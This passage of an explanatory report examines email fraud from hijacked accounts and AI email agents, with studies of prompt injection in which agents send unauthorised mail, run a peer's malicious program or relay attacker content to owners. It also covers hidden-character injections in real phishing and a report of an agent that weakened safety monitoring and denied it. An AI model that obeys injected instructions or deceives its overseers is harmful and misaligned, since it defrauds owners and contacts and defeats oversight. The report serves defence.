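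| Agent's model | No earlier requests | After proper requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents learned from a record of good behaviour what normal requests looked like, and they noticed more often when one did not fit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker might exploit this by sending slightly improper requests early on, so that the agent learns the wrong limits.

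The agents carried out more than 90% of the requests that fell within the delegation, as the owner wanted. A thief in the delegated colleague's mailbox could therefore expect the same compliance with requests of the usual kind, and would not need to persuade the agent to send invoices or customer lists if the colleague routinely asks for them.

In a third experiment, an internal colleague forwarded an outsider's email to the agent with two requests. The agent was authorised to do one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. Without an explicit rule about outside contacts, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised email in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the owner added that external communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Nobody had tried to deceive the agents.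 They extended the permission for one request to the other because the two arrived together, and the contact who received the commitment would have had good reason to rely on it.

Requests between agents may meet even less resistance. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which one agent asked another, which had command-line access, to run a malicious program, and every model tested did so. The researchers otherwise used the same set-up as in their other attacks, so they attribute the result to agents' trust in their peers. The test did not involve email, and the models are now more than a year old, so the result may no longer hold.

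Models can judge how much to trust a peer when they have evidence. *Epistemic Context Learning*, a 2026 study of systems in which several models work together, gave models the past answers of four peer agents and measured how often they identified the most reliable one. On one set of questions, most models did so more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored between 40% and 52.5%. Guessing would give 25%. Oppenheimer's readers used the same skill, and hijacking defeats it in the same way, because past answers show how reliable an agent was before somebody took control of it.

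If agents accept emails from other people's agents, a hijacked agent could try to steer the ones it writes to. If this worked as often as phishing sent to contacts did (67.5%), and each hijacked agent could reach two contacts with similar agents, each would hijack 1.35 others on average. The attack would then spread by itself until it ran out of agents or somebody stopped it. The trials did not test this, because they only sent contacts a link for a person to click.

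### The agent's report to its owner

An owner who reads an agent's summaries instead of the emails trusts the agent to report them accurately. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, the agent's reports to its owner were the easiest channel to corrupt. When the owner asked the agent to read out the latest email, in 95 of 120 trials it gave the attacker's invented content, such as a notice to pay an electricity bill at a certain web address. Requiring the owner to approve outgoing mail does not prevent this attack, because it needs no permission to send anything.

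A summary also removes the signs that might have warned the owner. Someone who opens a suspicious email can see a strange address or a clumsy layout. In the summary, the same request appears in the assistant's usual tidy prose, listed with genuine messages. The owner may well trust it because the assistant has been right before. The trials checked only the agent's output and did not test whether owners would pay.

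Some defences can make the agent's reports worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the two versions of Llama about 4,300 emails containing injections that people wrote for a public contest, and told them to summarise each email and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of them and the one with extra safety training flagged only 54.6%. The second model's owner would be safe from those emails but would often not learn that someone had attempted an attack.

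An agent's account of its own actions can be false even without an outside attacker. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News (October 2026). An owner who hears from a puzzled colleague about an email should therefore check the sent folder and the provider's records rather than rely on the agent's answer.

### Attempts in real mail

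Criminals have begun to put hidden instructions into real emails, but most of these seem to have been aimed at security filters rather than at people's AI agents. Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that nearly all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real mail tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. If this works, a phishing email reaches a person, but no AI agent takes any action. Sublime Security also described a cruder version, in which the attacker pastes in text from a newsletter that filters are known to accept. This could sway a filter if the rest of the email showed few signs of being malicious, but Sublime caught the example it published.

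Such attempts are hard to count because the characters used to hide instructions also have other uses. Microsoft (2026) searched email for instructions written in invisible characters that a computer can still read. The first version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the search, matches jumped on February 9, 2026, but these were phishing emails on financial themes, whose senders had used the characters to get past filters, not to instruct an AI.

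Evidence of attacks on agents grew stronger in the autumn. On October 7, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda had found phishing emails intended to manipulate both the person and the person's AI assistant. A few days later, Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* warned small Australian firms about the same tactic, noting that they often approve payments based on an email alone.

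Sublime Security observed a more specific example on October 22. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that claimed to come from a North American cybersecurity company. Most recipients were financial controllers. The emails posed as messages from the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's own firm, included invented earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The fake ServiceNow invoices of August were similar, but these emails also contained a passage meant for any agent that summarised or acted on them. The passage was written in invisible characters, with formatting that would have hidden even ordinary text.

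The senders had not hijacked the chief executive's account, so a controller who checked the address could have spotted the fraud, but one who saw only an assistant's summary might not have seen the address. These reports show that criminals are trying to reach agents, but not how many agents obeyed. Their main sources are also companies that sell email security. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges, as the UK's NCSC did, that no complete technical solution exists.

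### How many mailboxes have an agent

The number of possible targets has grown quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). On December 2, OpenAI opened its dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Dots can send email and make purchases.

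Zuckerberg's figure counts accounts, and many of those users may never connect a mailbox. If one in a hundred did and let the agent send mail without asking, a stranger could still try to steer 100,000 agents. It is uncertain how easily those agents could be steered. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* covers 63 applications found through GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. Its results may not carry over to products whose makers also control the model and can add their own checks.

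## Countermeasures when the account is real

In the earlier example with invented numbers, thieves sent 1,000 fraudulent payment requests, 800 from other addresses and 200 from the managing director's real account. Perfect email authentication would stop the 800 but let the 200 through. To stop the 200, a firm has to keep thieves out of the account or check something they don't control even after they get in.

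### Authentication and sender warnings

Email authentication is still worth having because it blocks the easiest forgeries. Warnings on messages that fail it help somewhat, although they cut clicks by less than a third in the Virginia Tech test. Neither helps against a hijacked account, because the firm's own servers send the thief's mail and it passes every check.

Warning banners on outside mail may even help the thief. Many firms use them, so staff learn to relax when there is no banner, as with mail from a colleague's hijacked account. In the university trial, the employees who entered data and answered the questionnaire strongly agreed that the internal address had influenced their trust.

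Filters can look at what an account does. The detector in the 2019 lateral phishing study did this, but it would have missed a single request to change bank details.

### Keeping thieves out

The session theft described earlier works because a password or texted code is valid wherever the victim types it, so a fake page can pass both to the real service. A hardware security key removes this weakness. When a user signs in, the service sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site the user is on, and the key signs both with a secret that never leaves it. A signature made on a fake page contains the wrong address, so the real service rejects it even if the victim was fooled.

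*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that organisations with limited money may gain more from security keys, and from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, than from training. The study measured only training, so its support for keys is based on how they work. It also mentions operational problems and difficulties for users.

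Keys block only one route into an account. The intruders who targeted the SEC reset a password through a hijacked phone number, those who targeted Twitter used the company's support tools, and those who targeted Binance infected employees' computers. Malware on a computer can copy the session token even after a secure login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, notes that anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. It recommends tokens that work only with a secret key held by the device that received them, which would make many of these thefts useless.

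Once a firm discovers a takeover, it has to cancel the open sessions, remove the thief's mailbox rules and authenticator apps, and change the password. This reliably ends the thief's access, but recipients can still be deceived by the emails already sent. Sessions that expire quickly limit the damage even if nobody notices the thief, but everybody has to log in more often.

### What training changes

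UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, regularly sends its staff fake phishing emails. In 2023 it ran these tests as a randomised trial with 19,789 employees, which Ho and colleagues analysed. Each month for eight months, every employee got one of ten fake emails. Each of the five groups had about 3,950 people and saw something different after clicking the link. The control group saw an error page. The other four saw training, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and was either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

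Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered much more:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

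The effect was small partly because only people who clicked got any training, typically about a tenth of an email's recipients. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though they may already have been more careful. Those who completed several static pages had higher odds of clicking. The compulsory annual course made no visible difference, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

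An earlier trial was even less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click did not help. With training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 without it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) later found small gains from training, but Ho and colleagues report that emails merely warning staff of the consequences of failing another test worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists.

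The hospital's trial counted clicks, not stolen passwords or payments, and used template emails on topics such as dress codes. If a thief took over a supervisor's account and wrote to 20 of the supervisor's staff, each with the university trial's 10.9% chance of entering data, the chance that at least one would do so is about 90%. If training cut each person's risk by 9.5%, the hospital trial's reduction in odds, the chance would still be about 87%.

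Training often includes advice to check the sender, which helps against forgeries and look-alike addresses. The check catches nothing when the account is hijacked, and it may even make the clerk more willing to pay. All but one of the victims who answered the university's questionnaire said they had checked the message first.

Advice about the request itself would still apply. A firm can tell its staff to confirm any message that asks for a password or changes where money goes, whoever sent it, and to report doubtful messages to the security team instead of replying. At the energy companies, people who doubted the messages wrote to the intruder, when a report to the security team could have ended the intruder's session. Ho and colleagues note that some employees report mass phishing quickly, which may protect the others. None of these trials tested whether training makes an accounts department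 follow a payment procedure more faithfully, which is the result that would matter most here.

### Confirming by a second channel

A clerk who checks a payment request by replying in the same email thread learns only that somebody with access to the mailbox wants the payment to go through. A phone call is a better check if the clerk dials a number the firm already had on file, because the thief would have to answer that phone as well as clone a voice. On an incoming call, the managing director's voice is the only evidence that the new bank account is genuine, and AI can clone it. The FBI's AI-related complaints about business email compromise for 2025 involved cloned voices as well as AI-written emails, according to iTnews. In *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator similarly advises consumers to hang up on a caller who claims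 to be their bank and asks for money, then ring the bank on its public number.

Phoning to confirm a change of bank details can also fail. A SIM swap, like the one used against the SEC, sends the clerk's call to the thief. The number in the email's signature may be the thief's own, and so may a number in a contact list that the thief could edit. The clerk also has to call the supplier, because only the supplier knows whether it has a new bank. If fraudsters posing as the supplier have already deceived the managing director, the director will sincerely confirm the change.

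Many firms also require two people to approve a large payment. How much this adds depends on whether the second person looks at different evidence. Suppose each approver would spot a given fraud 30% of the time. If their judgments are independent, both miss it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for one approver. If both rely on the sender's address, they miss the same frauds, and the second approval adds nothing. If approval is given by email, a thief with access to the second approver's mailbox can approve the payment. The second approver should sign in to the payment system separately and have some evidence other than the email, such as a note of who phoned the supplier and on what number.

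### Checking the name on the bank account

A bank can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account without seeing the email. In the UK this service is called Confirmation of Payee. The payer enters a name and account number, the receiving bank reports whether they match, and the payer decides whether to continue. The check takes place when somebody sets up a new payee or changes an existing payee's account details, and a thief needs the clerk to do one of these.

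PSR's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) reports that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen 59% since the service began in 2020, and that losses from some types of fraud have fallen 20% to 40%. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the Pay.UK team that built the service, explains that the 59% is a fall in claims per payment, so growth in the number of payments does not distort it.

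Both figures are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. The 59% comes from Pay.UK, which runs the service, while the article cites a report by UK Finance, a trade body, for the fall in fraud losses. The timing supports the 59%. According to PSR's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), mistaken payments began to fall in early 2020, when the first big banks switched the service on, and fell further as others joined.

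The evidence on fraud is less clear. Relevant scams, including false invoices and fake chief executives, rose at the six largest banking groups during 2020, a year when the pandemic helped fraudsters. But late that year, scam payments into banks with the name check fell while those into banks without it rose. Thieves apparently moved their accounts to avoid the check, which suggests that it worked and that it needs to cover every bank. It now covers more than 99% of the payment firms that start transfers on the UK's Faster Payments system. In July 2026, the PSR proposed extending the legal duty beyond its November 1 expiry date.

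The Netherlands had a similar experience. Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* describes a Dutch bank where invoice fraud fell significantly within the country and moved to cross-border payments. SurePay, which sells the Dutch IBAN-name check, says reported scams among its customers fell by 81%, according to PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud*, though the company's own figure probably shows the check at its best.

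Thieves have also found ways around the check. The PSR's 2021 review describes fraudsters who explained away a mismatch by telling victims that the account was too new to show up, and others who used accounts that gave a match. A hijacked mailbox can make an excuse for a mismatch more believable. "The bank may show a different name, please ignore it" sounds suspicious from a stranger, but it is plausible from a managing director who says the supplier has merged with another firm. The message does not change the result of the bank's check, but it may persuade the clerk to ignore a mismatch.

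Since October 9, 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer the Verification of Payee check free on euro transfers. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. With a close match, the payer sees the real name on the account. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million checks in its service's first five months.

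The payee's name often fails to match the account name even when a payment is genuine. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, reports 60% full matches, 19% close matches, 14% with no match and 7% that the banks could not verify. Most of the 14% must be harmless, since a company's trading name often differs from its legal one.

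A mismatch is still informative. The PSR cites an estimate by Form3, a payments company, that payments with a mismatched name are 25 times more likely to be fraudulent. In the earlier example, the clerk receives 9,110 requests from the managing director's real account, of which 200 are fraudulent. If 14% of the genuine requests give no match, a 25-fold difference implies that about 82% of the frauds do too. The table compares three rules for when to phone, assuming that a call always exposes a fraud. Its last row comes from the earlier case in which thieves imitate the director's style.

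| The clerk phones about | Calls | Frauds caught (of 200) | Calls per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 9,110 | 200 | 46 |
| Requests where the bank finds no match | 1,411 | 164 | 9 |
| Requests that sound wrong | 911 | 20 | 46 |

Against a good imitator, tone is no better than chance for deciding which calls to make. Using the bank's answer instead avoids about 85% of the calls but misses 36 frauds. These figures combine British, Luxembourgish and invented numbers, so they only illustrate the pattern.

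The best UK fraud data contain little information about payments by firms. The official figures on reimbursing scam victims exclude business transactions and international payments, according to PSR notes. Frontier Economics' 2026 evaluation covered reimbursement rather than the name check.

### Getting the money back

Freezing stolen money also works regardless of which account sent the message. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the FBI does this within the United States. If a victim reports a transfer and the case meets the criteria, the Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the recipient's account.

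Banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 2025, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). That rate covers only the 3,900 cases that the FBI team took up. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* describes one of the team's successes, a property fraud that began with a business email compromise (BEC), in which it froze $1.3 million. Even if all 3,900 cases had involved BEC, they would have been at most 16% of that year's 24,768 BEC complaints. The average case involved about $297,000, more than twice the average BEC loss, so the team seems to deal mostly with large transfers. Frozen money must also still be returned to the victim.

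Stolen money can sometimes be frozen if the fraud is discovered quickly, but a thief who controls the payer's mailbox can delay the discovery. When the unpaid supplier writes to ask where its money is, the thief can delete the message or promise payment next week. After the first payment to a new account, a clerk can bypass the mailbox by phoning the supplier to ask whether the money has arrived, which may reveal the fraud in time for a freeze.

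### An agent's permission to send

When the sender is the owner's own AI agent, changing the password doesn't help, because nobody has broken into the account. The most direct safeguard is to require the agent to ask its owner before it sends anything. Most of the applications in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* did not require this.

The main objection to having owners approve an agent's messages is that people stop reading what they approve. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim approves one. If an agent drafts 40 messages a day and one attack gets through every 60 working days, the owner approves about 2,400 harmless messages for each harmful one. One remedy is to ask less often, such as through the "flight plans" NIST mentions, in which the owner approves a series of actions in advance. A firm could also require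 approval only for messages that contain links, mention payments or go to new recipients. The request should show the actual message and its recipients, because a hijacked agent may describe its own email wrongly.

Narrower permissions prevent harm even when nobody is watching. An agent that can only write drafts cannot send a phishing link, even if an attacker misleads it. But agents need enough access to do their work, and in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimal permissions when an agent's actions are hard to predict. Granting access for one task and letting it expire partly solves this problem. For example, an agent planning a trip can have permission to write to hotels for an hour, but not to the finance team. These limits don't stop an agent that is allowed to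 write to the finance team from sending it false information.

Explicit rules help too. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forwarded-email experiment, the owner's rule about external communication prevented most or all of the unauthorised messages. But an attacker may persuade an agent to ignore an instruction, so a permission that the mail server enforces is safer.

Checking the mailbox's actual state had the best measured result, stopping every attack in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. But an attacker who knew about these checks would avoid claims the provider can disprove and invent something only the owner can verify. The checks therefore reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask but do not eliminate them.

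### Agents with identities of their own

Many people give an agent their own login. The service then can't tell the agent from the person, and neither can an investigator reading the records. NIST argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person who runs it. A firm could then cancel a misbehaving agent's access without locking out its owner, and its logs would show whether the agent or the owner had sent an email.

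Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to plan a demonstration project on these lines. The project would apply existing standards for delegated access, link each agent to a particular user and record its actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the work as still soliciting comments ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the US administration's name for AI). The project starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outsiders for later, so it won't at first help a clerk who gets a message from a supplier's agent. Consumer agents are harder still, since a business has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves.

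An agent's identity has the same limitation as email authentication. It proves which agent acted, but it remains valid after a prompt injection. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from government agencies, describes how a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs. The guidance therefore recommends giving each agent narrow privileges as well as a distinct identity.

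Separate identities would also let an email provider mark messages sent by an agent. The provider would have to add the mark, because a hijacked agent could leave it out. Readers may ignore it, as the experiments with AI labels suggest, especially once agents send most routine mail. But a firm can, for instance, forbid accounts staff to change bank details based on a marked message, a rule that applies even if nobody finds the message suspicious. The rule would not stop a human thief, who can sign in as the owner and send unmarked mail.

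### What suspicion costs

A firm could also urge its staff to be more suspicious of everything, which would stop some frauds but block many more genuine requests. The trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved for agents applies equally to a clerk who cannot tell a thief's request from the managing director's. If the clerk ignores 30% of the 9,110 requests from the real account, that stops 60 of the 200 frauds and blocks 2,673 genuine requests, about 45 for each fraud stopped. Suppliers go unpaid and colleagues have to ask twice. AI agents have the same problem, as the false alarms in the test by Tan and colleagues showed.

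Simulated phishing has drawbacks as well. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found it left employees stressed, tired of security warnings and less confident, and made extra work for the technical staff who handle false reports. Checking the payee at the time of payment may be less of a burden. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reported that these checks had little effect on the number of transfers in France, although banks had feared that warnings would make customers give up. In the first month, 80% of 180 million payments there gave a full or partial match.

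Calls cost time too, and whether one is worthwhile depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a call costs €10 in staff time. The table shows how large a payment must be before the expected loss exceeds that cost, when the request comes from the right address:

| Share of frauds that use the real account | If 1 request in 10 is fraudulent | If 1 request in 1,000 is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €8,900 | €990,000 |
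| 20% | €460 | €49,000 |

A false change of bank details diverts every later invoice until somebody notices, which took about four months in Arlington. A call to check the change protects all those payments, so it can be worthwhile even if fraud is too rare to justify a call about a single €5,000 invoice. Suppliers also rarely change banks, so few calls are needed. A firm whose suppliers change banks 20 times a year would spend €200 a year on calls. At the average BEC loss of $123,000, the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one fraud about every 600 years.
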